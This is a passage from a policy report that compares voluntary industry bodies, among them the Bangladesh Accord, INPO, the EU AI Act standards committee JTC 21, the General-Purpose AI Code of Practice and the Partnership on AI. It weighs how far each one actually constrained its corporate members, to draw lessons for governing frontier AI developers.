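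GNI members did sometimes act in line with the principles. In 2013 Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and Facebook asked the US surveillance court for permission to publish more about the orders they received, which took legal effort and put them in open conflict with their own government. But they also needed to reassure foreign customers after Snowden's revelations. Twitter, which wasn't a GNI member, sued the US government over similar restrictions in 2014. GNI may have given its members useful advice and allies, but Twitter's lawsuit makes it hard to attribute their willingness to fight to membership.

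### The Bangladesh Accord and the Alliance

The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh gave outside members more power than GNI did. Clothing brands and trade unions signed it in 2013, after the Rana Plaza building collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Almost 200 brands and retailers from over 20 countries eventually joined, including Adidas, H&M, Marks & Spencer and Tesco, according to DW.

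Two large buyers, Gap and Walmart, declined to sign the Accord, and Gap objected to the legal liability it created. Both companies joined other North American companies in setting up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, the body in Boudreau's randomised trial. This fits Lerner and Tirole's model of companies choosing between certifiers quite well, because the buyers that disliked the stricter body created another with terms they preferred.

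| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Almost 200 brands and retailers, with trade unions | 29 buyers and retailers |
| Board | Equal numbers of company and union seats, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization | Company representatives and some outside directors |
| Factories covered | More than 1,600 | More than 600 |
| Could unions take a member to binding arbitration? | Yes | No |
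| Share of initially identified repairs completed by 2018, by each body's own count | About 85% | About 93% |

Engineers working for the Accord inspected factories for fire, electrical and structural hazards. They published each factory's results and the repairs its owner had to make, so workers and journalists could see which factories had fallen behind. Brands had to stop buying from a supplier that refused to cooperate.

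The Accord also required the brands to make their suppliers finish repairs by fixed deadlines and to negotiate prices and other terms that made the repairs affordable. These duties were central to the claims that two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, brought against two fashion brands in 2016, according to IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration*.

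Both brands settled. IndustriALL reported that one agreed to pay $2 million toward repairs at more than 150 factories and another $300,000 to a fund that the unions used to support workers. By July 2018 the brands had met all the settlement terms, including payments of more than $2.3 million (*IndustriALL's Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases*, 2018). IndustriALL was a party to the dispute and had reason to present the outcome as a victory, but the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Tribunal Issues Termination Orders Following Settlement by the Parties* (2018) independently confirms that both cases ended in settlements.

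This is better evidence than the Alliance trial that powerful members can be constrained, because here a buyer paid. The brand had more than a year to offer the money before the unions brought a case, so it probably would not have paid when it did if they had lacked the right to bring one.

Two million dollars, or about $13,000 per factory, was a small penalty for a global brand, though. The arbitrators never decided whether either company had broken the rules, and confidentiality spared both brands public embarrassment. The company's name is blacked out in the published version of one order, the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Termination Order* (2018). The prospect of arbitration may have influenced other brands more than the payments did, but nobody can observe how many would otherwise have missed their deadlines.

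The Accord's terms clearly gave unions a way to hold brands to their promises, but the completion rates don't show how many extra repairs this produced or whether it made factories safer. The Alliance reported a higher completion rate than the Accord, even though unions had much less power in it. But the Alliance also had fewer than half as many factories, and its members may have chosen better suppliers to begin with. Each body counted its own repairs, and replacing a fire door could count the same as strengthening a building's columns.

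A similar arrangement for AI would need developers to sign a contract with organisations outside the industry. If a developer shortened a promised four-week safety test to one week, a member such as a civil society group could take it to arbitration without the other developers' agreement, so the case would not depend on rivals' willingness to punish each other. The main difficulty would be persuading developers to sign. The brands signed when the deaths at Rana Plaza were still in the news.

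### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The US nuclear industry created its own oversight body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. All the country's nuclear operators belong to it. The plants fund INPO and their executives govern it, so it isn't multi-stakeholder, but it has more influence over its members than most bodies with outside directors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes an unusual bargain in which the industry oversees INPO but has also given it ample authority to press individual members to change.

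The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sets performance objectives for areas such as training, maintenance and control-room conduct. Teams that include experienced employees from other plants visit each site about every two years, watch people work and give the plant an overall rating from 1, the best, to 5. A visiting operator knows what a well-run control room looks like and is harder to mislead than an auditor who only checks documents.

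INPO keeps its reports private, but Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) describes a meeting on plant evaluations that chief executives must attend. Executives whose plants have done badly have to face their peers from the rest of the industry. The chairman of American Electric Power told the publication that he always knew what was going on at his company's two nuclear units but was less sure about two of its coal-fired ones.

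Nuclear plant operators listen to each other partly because another serious accident at any one plant could turn the public against nuclear power everywhere, however well the other plants were run. The title of Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the main history of INPO, refers to this shared risk.

Insurance makes part of that shared risk financial. Under the Price-Anderson Act, owners buy $500 million of private liability cover for each reactor site, and an industry pool brings the total available to more than $16 billion (*NRC's Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*). If an accident costs more than the private cover, the owners of all the reactors pay into the pool, however far they are from the accident. If one caused $2 billion of damage, they would owe the remaining $1.5 billion, or about $16 million per reactor if split evenly across roughly 95 reactors.

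The operators also share the risk of damage to their plants. A mutual company owned by its policyholders insures essentially all US nuclear utility property, according to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024). Devanney, a commentator who much prefers INPO to the government regulator, claims that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. If so, companies that run reactors effectively have to join INPO, though membership is nominally voluntary.

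INPO also relies on pressure from the government regulator. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting its owner to fix the problems. After the shutdown, INPO sent the owner's board a scathing assessment of the company's management, and the chief executive and the president both left. Peer pressure alone had failed at the worst plant, but it became much more effective once the shutdown was costing the owner money every day.

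US reactors went from producing less than 60 percent of their potential output in 1980 to about 90 percent in the early 2000s. Unplanned shutdowns also became much less common. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but every operator belonged to it, so there are no similar non-members to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and later changes in electricity markets gave owners stronger reasons to keep their reactors running.

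Frontier AI developers have only some of the incentives that made INPO work. A disaster caused by one company's model could lead to a strict law for every developer, which gives them some reason to care about each other's safety. But a developer doesn't have to pay a share of a rival's damages, and might gain customers from the rival's accident. A compulsory insurance pool modelled on Price-Anderson would make developers share the cost, giving each a financial reason to demand good evidence about how the others tested their models.

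### A review of 40 initiatives

The non-profit MSI Integrity spent a decade studying bodies that bring companies and other groups together to protect human rights. Its report *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) draws on an examination of 40 of them. Each had a governing body with several kinds of member, set international standards that affected human rights, and had some way of assuring outsiders that members complied, such as monitoring, reporting or a complaints procedure.

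MSI Integrity concluded that the initiatives were not effective at holding companies to account, protecting people from abuses or helping victims obtain a remedy. It thought they could still help companies and their critics learn from each other and build trust, which is much the same as what EFF appreciated about GNI.

The review compared how initiatives were designed and run, and looked for patterns across the field. This approach is good at finding common weaknesses, such as a complaints procedure that workers can't use. But it can't measure how much better or worse members behaved than they would have without the initiatives. The review can therefore support its finding that these bodies don't reliably protect human rights, but showing that they make no difference would require comparisons like those in the research on Responsible Care.

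The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre collected responses to the report in a series called *Rethinking MSIs*. In one of them, Harvard Law School's human rights clinic asked whether it was time to bury such initiatives and answered "not so fast". The clinic noted that the report had appeared when the pandemic and the Black Lives Matter movement were exposing fatal weaknesses in national and global governance. Those weaknesses matter when choosing an alternative, because closing an initiative that protects workers poorly could leave them worse off if the local government would protect them even less. A weak initiative does more harm where it replaces a law that would have worked, and the experiments on demand for regulation suggest that this might happen.

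### What the stronger cases have in common

Members of the Bangladesh Accord and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had strong reasons to follow the rules. A brand that ignored them could face arbitration, and a nuclear operator could face pressure from its peers, its insurer and a regulator with the power to close its plant. Companies could ignore Do Not Track without penalty. The Global Network Initiative could expel a member, but a company as large as Google would probably have lost little beyond some goodwill.

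The stronger bodies also checked physical conditions or watched people at work. An engineer can see a cracked column, and an experienced operator can tell when a control room is badly run. GNI's assessors depended more on what the company could show them. AI evaluators would be closer to the engineers if they could test a model directly, and to GNI's assessors if they could only read the developer's account of its own tests.

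The Accord published its inspections and gave unions half the seats, while INPO keeps its reports private and has no outside groups among its governors. Publicity and wide membership look important, but they may therefore be replaceable if companies face pressure from another source. INPO could probably work in private because the NRC inspected the same plants, and FINRA also has a government supervisor. A group of AI developers with secret reports and no regulator behind it would face neither public nor government scrutiny.

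Both bodies also began soon after a disaster, when companies had unusually strong reasons to accept strict terms. A disaster is not sufficient on its own, because Responsible Care followed the deaths at Bhopal and achieved little. It may still have been necessary, but we can't tell from these histories.

These four cases also can't show how often consortia work. Two of the bodies were fairly strong, but all four are well known because of how they succeeded or failed. With so few cases, several explanations for the difference fit equally well. The two stronger bodies could punish their members, but they also dealt with buildings and reactors, while the two weaker ones dealt with data held by internet companies. If the type of industry made the difference, that would be discouraging for AI, because Google and Microsoft took part in both of the weaker bodies, Do Not Track and GNI, and now belong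 to the Frontier Model Forum.

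## Who writes the rules in AI standards bodies and drafting processes

The Do Not Track group spent two years arguing over text, and its co-chairs had to decide whose draft to work from. The bodies that write AI rules make the same kind of choice. Researchers can study who influences these bodies by counting members by affiliation, measuring how much each member contributes, or tracing whose proposals survive from one draft to the next.

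Counting members is the easiest way to measure influence, but attendance doesn't prove influence. Twelve company employees on a committee of twenty could sit quietly while two academics write the standard. Counting contributions, such as comments or pages of draft text, avoids crediting silent members, but someone can submit 200 comments and lose every argument.

Only tracing comes close to measuring influence, because it compares what members asked for with what they got. But counting accepted changes doesn't show how much each one matters. If companies get 30 of their 40 proposed changes into a draft and charities get 5 of their 20, the companies have the higher success rate, but their changes might mostly correct terminology, while one of the charities' might add an outside audit. The drafters may also have planned some changes before anyone asked. Comparing drafts also can't reveal a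 clause that nobody proposed because a large company was sure to reject it.

### Counting the members of JTC 21

The European Union's AI Act sets broad duties for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as reducing risks to an acceptable level. These systems include those that employers use to screen job applicants. The Act leaves much of the detail to technical standards, which JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, writes at the European Commission's request. If the Commission approves a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume that the company meets the legal duties the standard covers.

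CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, so *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, relied mainly on LinkedIn to identify them. It found 143 people who said they worked on the committee or whom other members had described as doing so.

| Affiliation | People | Share of those found |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
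| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Other | 29 | 20% |

The report's headline figure of 55 percent counts consultancies together with corporations. Corporate Europe Observatory had some reason to combine them, since consultants don't have to declare whom they represent. Its sources also suggested that large companies paid consultants to speak for them in countries where the companies had no office. But it isn't publicly known how many of the 24 consultants did this. Without the consultants, corporations are still the largest group but fall well short of a majority.

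The sample is also incomplete. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) reports that the committee has more than 300 experts. If it had exactly 300, the sample would be missing 157 of them, and the true share of corporations and consultancies could be anywhere from 26 to 78 percent. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in who mentions the committee online. That seems optimistic, because consultants who sell standards expertise have more reason to advertise the work than civil servants do.

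The European Commission has given two different answers about who participates. In January 2025 it told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry still supplied the majority of participants, though civil society had more experts than it did for other safety laws. In February 2026 it cited a questionnaire, launched in March 2025 by JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

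The two counts may differ partly because they classify consultants differently. A self-employed consultant could reasonably tick "independent" on a questionnaire, while Corporate Europe Observatory would have counted the same person as industry. Counting all 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample as non-industry would raise the non-industry share from 45 to 62 percent. Outsiders can't check whether this explains the difference because the questionnaire's results are on a private platform. The Commission says it has no official statistics, and the membership list it can see shows only which national standards body appointed each expert.

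National bodies cast the votes, so a count of individuals would be a poor guide to them. A company with offices in several countries can join several of those bodies. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about people from seven countries who raised the same point and turned out to "all have the same line manager". A former employee of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, described something similar on the record. The national committees also have few members from civil society, who made up 4 percent of the French committee and 2 of the 89 people on the British one.

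The EU funds four organisations to represent consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses in standard-setting. They have no vote, but one of them, Small Business Standards, chairs the working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group. Money limits what they can do. ETUC gets an average of €366,000 a year from the EU for all its standards work, of which AI is only a part.

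Much less is known about who contributes. An officer of one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people followed the AI work and at most five wrote the standards. If other committees are similar, the balance among a few dozen active people matters far more than that among 300 members.

### What happened to ISO/IEC 42001

Outsiders can partly trace the proposal for Europe to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as the quality management standard under the AI Act. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its use of AI. According to an expert who sat on both the international committee and JTC 21, large US technology companies pushed hard for its adoption. A Microsoft employee who had edited the international text was also JTC 21's editor for the proposal.

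Other experts objected that ISO/IEC 42001 was about organisations, whereas the Act regulates products, and that its definition of risk could have let a company weigh harm to people's rights against its own opportunities and profit. The European Commission assessed the standard and ruled it unsuitable. JTC 21 then agreed to review it line by line, keeping what fitted the Act and rewriting the rest.

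The companies therefore lost on their main request, even though one of their own people was the editor. That is evidence against the view that they control the committee. But they may have kept much of the wording. Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing were highly similar to international ones. Seven of those international texts had a named editor, and six of the editors worked for companies. So a company that can't get a text through JTC 21 can still write the international version that JTC 21 starts from. The organisations that the EU funds to represent consumers and workers have no automatic right to attend the international meetings.

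The dispute also delayed work on quality management by more than a year. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that companies wanted the delay, though they offered no proof. The missing standards were one reason the Act's duties for high-risk systems were postponed. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* says the postponement was meant to give time for standards and other support to be ready. Providers of stand-alone systems gained sixteen months without those duties.

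### The standards in late 2026

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first finished standard for the AI Act in July 2026. The Commission has since cited it in the Official Journal, and Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that companies following it are presumed to conform with Article 17, which requires a quality management system. Most of the other standards are late. The original deadline was April 2025, according to the Council of the European Union, and the Commission later extended it to August 2026. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité still lists the standards on risk management and trustworthiness as under development, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives January 2027 as the projected date for the cybersecurity standard.

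The one standard with legal effect so far covers management systems, as did the Responsible Care audits, which made no measurable difference to emissions. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that standards tend to focus on process, which makes outcomes harder to enforce. A company could follow every step for detecting bias in a hiring system and still sell a system that discriminates.

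Attempts to speed up the work may also have narrowed the group that does it. A draft normally goes to a public enquiry and then to a formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets some AI standards skip the vote if the enquiry goes well, with the committee dealing with comments from the enquiry in the next version. If a consumer group spotted a loophole, companies could be relying on the standard before anyone closed it. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that small groups of already active experts would also finish some of the drafts. This arrangement favours organisations that can spare staff for the work.

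The public still can't see the agendas, the minutes or the names of the people involved. The Commission argues that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. After a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, took up the case. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the Ombudsman noted that the EU's top court has ordered disclosure of finished standards but hasn't ruled on preparatory documents. That November, the Ombudsman formally asked the Commission for greater transparency (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

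### Drafting the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

JTC 21's standards mainly concern high-risk uses of AI. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more important for frontier developers. It explains how companies can meet the Act's separate duties for general-purpose models. The Commission gave the drafting to independent chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake and various academics. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals asked to take part.

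With that many participants, time with the chairs was scarce. If each participant spoke for two minutes, a single round of comments would take 33 hours. The developers of general-purpose models had their own workshops with the chairs, which other participants couldn't attend. A report by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, quoted in Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions*, concluded that big technology companies had "structural advantages" from early on. Corporate Europe Observatory had also predicted that the companies would do most of the work, which was probably an exaggeration because the chairs decided what went into each draft.

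A developer can't satisfy the clause on outside testing with paperwork alone. In November 2024, the first draft asked developers of the most capable models to enable independent experts to assess those models as appropriate, which left developers a great deal of discretion. The third draft, in March 2025, would have required them to obtain an outside assessment before release unless the model counted as sufficiently safe. Industry groups protested that lawmakers had rejected compulsory outside assessment when they wrote the Act.

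The final Code of July 2025 kept the duty to use outside evaluators, with two exceptions. A developer is exempt if its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the full process, or if it has looked early enough and found nobody qualified, for example after a public call lasting 20 working days. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

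The outside testing requirement therefore remained despite opposition from the companies it would bind, and the final clause requires more than the first draft did. Some developers already used outside evaluators, so the requirement is less of a burden for them than for others. The second exception could become broad if developers set terms that few evaluators can meet. Developers also choose and pay their evaluators, the same arrangement that produced false readings in Gujarat.

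The first two drafts of the Code included large-scale discrimination among the risks that developers would always have to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of further risks for them to consider, and the final Code names only four compulsory risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Civil society groups objected to the change. Companies had reason to welcome it, but some safety researchers also wanted the Code to concentrate on the most severe harms. Other participants weren't in the developers' workshops, so they can't check whether the new wording matches what companies asked for there.

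### What signing the Code does

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta was the only member of the Frontier Model Forum that refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Its refusal suggests that the Code imposed real demands, although Meta was also making a political case against European regulation at the time. Outside testing was evidently not why xAI declined the other chapters, since it accepted the safety chapter.

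The Act binds developers whether or not they sign the Code. Signatories can use the Code to show how they comply, while companies that refuse have to do so by other adequate means. Signing gives less protection than following a harmonised standard, because it doesn't create a presumption of conformity. The Code can still add to what a company has to do in practice. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act contains relatively little on malicious misuse, whereas the Code requires strong cybersecurity and extensive measures to prevent misuse.

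Until August 2026 the Commission couldn't fine a developer for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum fine is €3 billion. If releasing a model early were worth €80 million, that fine would deter the company as long as the chance of receiving it was above about 2.7 percent. The Commission may impose much smaller fines, and it has had these powers too briefly to show how it will use them.

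Separate changes to the AI Act in July 2026 extended the AI Office's reach from general-purpose models to certain systems built on them. According to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*, the office, part of the Commission, now has sole responsibility for those systems. It can inspect companies and impose periodic penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover while a breach continues.

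A voluntary code written partly to suit the companies can therefore still constrain them if it interprets a binding law. An advertiser could ignore Do Not Track without legal risk, but Meta still has to comply with the AI Act.

### The NIST consortium

The US equivalent of JTC 21, the AI Safety Institute Consortium, grew to more than 280 member organisations. This was more than the number of members identified in JTC 21, but no law backed its work. Most members joined by signing a cooperative research and development agreement with NIST. Such agreements let a federal laboratory and its partners share staff, facilities and results, but the laboratory doesn't pay the partners. Members worked in groups on subjects such as red-teaming, capability evaluations and AI-generated content.

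NIST published its guidance from this period under its own name, including a draft on managing the risk of misuse of powerful models and a report on labelling and detecting AI-generated content. Consortium members could advise, but readers can't tell from the text which ideas came from a company, a university or NIST's own staff. The institute got access to unreleased models through separate agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, not through the consortium.

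Government control didn't keep the agenda stable. In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had sent consortium members a revised agreement that dropped AI safety, responsible AI and fairness from the skills it wanted from them, and that NIST was asking them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". A new administration had changed NIST's priorities, so no company had to outvote anyone.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it industry's main point of contact for testing. The members of the institute's consortium had signed their agreements with NIST, so the new name didn't end them, and the consortium continued in a less prominent role. It is unclear how much the consortium has influenced federal guidance since then. Its 280 members gave it little protection, perhaps because none of them had the right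 to make decisions.

### Agent2Agent and ERC-8004

Public archives make contributions to technical projects easier to measure. Wang and Zhang's *Revisiting Sustainability by Design in AI Protocol Governance* (2026) reviews their earlier comparison of two protocols that let AI agents from different organisations find and work with each other. Google launched the first, Agent2Agent, in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later. Anyone may contribute, but an eight-seat steering committee, whose initial seats all went to companies, makes the binding decisions. The second, ERC-8004, came out of the public standards process of Ethereum, a blockchain network, where anyone may join the discussion and no company committee has the final say.

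The researchers collected the public records of both projects, including 142 for ERC-8004. A large language model labelled the kind of argument each record made, a second program sorted the records by topic, and a network analysis mapped who interacted with whom. Automated labelling can cover far more records than a person could read, but the model can mislabel an ironic remark or a technical objection. A difference between the projects could partly reflect how accurately the model labels each community's style of writing.

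Participation was very unequal in both Agent2Agent and ERC-8004. A small core accounted for most of the interactions, while nearly half of Agent2Agent's participants and a third of ERC-8004's had no connections to anyone else. The largest connected group contained only about 29 percent of the Agent2Agent network and 33 percent of the ERC-8004 network. Making participation formally open did not by itself spread influence among the participants.

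The ERC-8004 network looked far more connected when the researchers added discussions of related protocols, bringing the total to 1,664 records covering 34 protocols. The largest connected group then included 92 percent of the network, because people who contributed to several discussions linked them together. Participation remained concentrated, so the greater connectedness does not mean that more people had a say.

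ERC-8004 participants concentrated on what the protocol should be, especially on trust and security, while Agent2Agent participants spread their attention across documentation, software tools and other work needed to put an existing protocol into use. Arguments about process made up 25.4 percent of the discussion in Agent2Agent and 13.9 percent in ERC-8004.

The company-led structure could explain this difference, but so could timing. Google had designed a working protocol before it invited others in, so the public had less reason to discuss basic questions. That is still a form of agenda control, and vote counts would not reveal it. Likewise, a consortium that starts from a developer's existing safety policy could have a lively public debate about how to apply the policy without discussing whether it is strict enough.

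The study measures participation and topics but doesn't trace whose proposals the projects adopted. Some of the isolated participants may have made one good suggestion that the core accepted. Interoperability is also easier to agree on than safety.

### The case for letting companies draft

The European Commission defends industry's large role in JTC 21 by arguing that turning legal duties into technical specifications takes highly technical people, many of whom work for the companies that will use the standards. Its officials reviewed all the committee's drafts in February 2025 and found that the level of detail in the technical requirements was one of the main problems. A rule that a system must be "robust" protects nobody until someone specifies a test, and an engineer who has run such tests is more likely to choose one that works.

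Corporate Europe Observatory wants JTC 21 to follow rules similar to those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replies that this would exclude every company that provides AI systems. Excluding them would probably make the standards worse, because the committee might set a test that is impossible for current systems or so easy that any system would pass.

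But companies can supply knowledge without writing the rule. The chairs of the Code of Practice heard from developers at length and then wrote the text themselves, and a duty to use outside evaluators stayed in. In JTC 21, by contrast, companies can propose their internal policies as the starting text. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies do this because a standard close to their own policy is easier to comply with. Such a draft may be practical and well tested, but it is unlikely to require anything the company doesn't already do.

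The evidence of capture is strongest on access and weaker on results. Companies have more staff, more seats in national committees and more meetings with drafters. But they failed to get ISO/IEC 42001 adopted or to remove outside testing from the Code, though discrimination did drop off the compulsory list. Three provisions are too few to settle the matter, and these three drew attention because they were controversial. Companies may get their way more often on dull clauses that nobody else has time to read.

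Standards committees already record the comments they receive on a draft and how they respond to each one. If CEN and CENELEC published those records with each commenter's employer, researchers could compare how often committees accepted proposals from companies and from other members across thousands of changes. Publishing the records would not require companies to contribute less.

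## What members and staff report about the Partnership on AI

A record of accepted comments would show which changes a company asked for, but not why it wanted them or what it said in private. Members and staff can sometimes describe both. The Partnership on AI, a broad forum founded by some of the companies it hopes to influence, is a good place to look for such testimony because both a departing member and the Partnership's own staff have publicly described how it works.

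### Who pays and who decides

The founding companies gave the Partnership a generous start. Apple joined the original six within months, and Tom Gruber, who worked on Siri, joined the first board, according to Campus Technology's *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board* (2017). The tax returns collected in ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society* show that the Partnership raised $17.7 million in 2017 and 2018 but spent only $3.8 million. It then ran a deficit every year from 2019 to 2023, and its net assets fell from $13.9 million to $6.6 million. In 2024 it raised $9.0 million and spent $8.4 million, nearly three times the Frontier Model Forum's revenue for 2025.

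Companies provided 80 percent of the Partnership on AI's revenue in 2024 and philanthropic funders 14 percent, according to its *2024 Annual Report*. In 2025 the shares were 53 and 47 percent, according to the *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). That is a large shift towards independence, but it covers only one year. The 2025 report gives no total revenue, so philanthropic funders may have given more, companies may have given less, or both.

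The Partnership on AI relies heavily on a few donors. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026), which covers 2024, lists $33.3 million in contributions over the previous five years. Donors who each gave more than 2 percent of the charity's total support in that period, or about $700,000, gave a combined $15.0 million above that threshold. If there were six such donors, for example, they gave $19.2 million in total, or 58 percent of all contributions. The figures don't identify the donors, and some may be foundations.

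The Partnership charges non-profit partners nothing. It treats its main corporate funding as general support, so a company can't use it to pay for a particular project or conclusion. But companies contribute annually, according to the Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, so one that dislikes the work could decline to give the next year.

The bylaws require equal numbers of company and non-profit directors, and Google and DeepMind share one seat. The board approves the overall research strategy and every new partner, but directors don't decide what an individual project recommends. Companies therefore have considerable control over which subjects the staff take up, because they hold half the votes, but less formal control over the findings. Employees of Microsoft and then Apple chaired the board until March 2026, when the Partnership on AI appointed Jatin Aythora, the BBC's director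 of research and development.

It is less clear how the Partnership decides the text of its guidance, since its public description of its governance gives no voting rule for this. VentureBeat (2020) reported that staff produced the policy papers and that the Partnership rarely revealed which members had contributed to them. Outsiders therefore can't compare what companies asked for with what they got, which is partly possible for the European standards.

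The Partnership had grown to more than 150 organisations in over 20 countries by 2026, according to its *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026). Its 2025 list of partners includes five of the six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) but not the sixth, Anthropic. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was a director of the Partnership in 2017. Most partners are non-profits, as they were in 2020, so the membership list suggests that civil society is well represented.

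### Access Now's resignation

Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, came to a different conclusion and resigned in October 2020 after about a year as a member. In its resignation letter, it said it had learned from other members and valued meeting them. But it saw an "increasingly smaller role" for civil society, and it had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or encouraged them to consult civil society systematically.

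Access Now also disagreed with the Partnership about what rules AI needed. It wanted companies to assess their effects on human rights, and an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance. It objected to approaches based on ethics or risk management, and recognised that a forum whose members held radically different views would never adopt its position.

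This last complaint is weak evidence of whether the companies were acting in good faith. Amazon and Microsoft were among the best-known sellers of facial recognition, and a body that needed their agreement was unlikely to call for a ban, even if its staff listened carefully to every member. The letter's claim about companies' attitudes is more relevant to whether the Partnership could constrain them. But Access Now had been a member for one year, so it would have seen only part of what companies did, and it gave no examples.

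Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's executive director, told VentureBeat that changing an industry's practices takes a long time and that nobody can rush a consensus among such different members. The Partnership had been running programmes for only two years. She said it was working closely with technology companies to change their behaviour, and hoped this would produce results over the following year. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership chose case by case where it could have the most effect, and wanted to help members debate the hard questions directly.

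Lyons offered little evidence that companies were already changing. She said Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a competition to build software that recognises AI-made videos, which the Partnership helped to oversee. Taking part in a competition is useful, but it doesn't require a company to change its products. Lyons also said that work on fairness and transparency had influenced how companies dealt with these problems internally, but she declined to name the companies. They may have needed confidentiality to speak candidly, but it meant that outsiders couldn't check whether she or Access Now was right.

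In June 2020, during the largest protests in US history, Amazon and Microsoft announced temporary halts to sales of facial recognition to police, which suggests that the pressure came from the protests rather than the Partnership. The Partnership had published an educational resource on the technology without saying whether anyone should use it. It had, however, opposed the use of algorithms to assess defendants before trial. A critic could reasonably suspect that the Partnership avoided criticising its funders' products, but two cases are too few to establish this.

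### What has happened since 2020

The membership lists give Access Now some support. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (which had already left the Global Network Initiative) were all partners in 2020, but none of them is on the 2025 list. The list doesn't give reasons, and some may have left because they had other priorities. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Article 19 and WITNESS, which all work on civil or human rights, are still on it.

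Civil society still has seats on the Partnership on AI's board, though Access Now had complained about influence rather than seats. Four of the six directors who joined in 2024 came from the ACLU, the Ford Foundation, the University of Pretoria and Brown University, and the other two came from Microsoft and Capital One. In August 2025 the Partnership added Christina Colclough, the founder of The Why Not Lab, and Helen King, a vice-president at Google DeepMind.

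Lyons's request for more time looks reasonable in one respect, because governments have used the Partnership's work. Its 2024 report lists citations by NIST and the US Departments of Labor and State, among others, and the Partnership contributed to the drafting of Europe's Code of Practice. These are signs of influence on the people who write rules. But a citation doesn't show that an agency adopted a recommendation, or that any company then had to do something burdensome.

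Corporate practice changed more slowly than she had hoped. She left in January 2021, and the Partnership didn't publish its most ambitious guidance for companies, the Synthetic Media Framework, until 2023.

### What participants said in private interviews

*Regulating Reality* (Leibowicz, 2025) gives the fullest account of how participants see the Partnership's work. It covers synthetic media, meaning images, video and audio generated or significantly altered with AI. Leibowicz studied two Partnership projects, the Deepfake Detection Challenge and the Synthetic Media Framework, and interviewed 23 people for an hour each.

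Thirteen of the interviewees worked for organisations that had taken part in at least one of the projects. Seven came from industry, three from civil society and three from the media. The other ten were government policymakers from North America and Europe who had not taken part. Leibowicz included them partly because they might be more critical. She worked from a common set of questions but let the conversations develop, then sorted the answers into themes.

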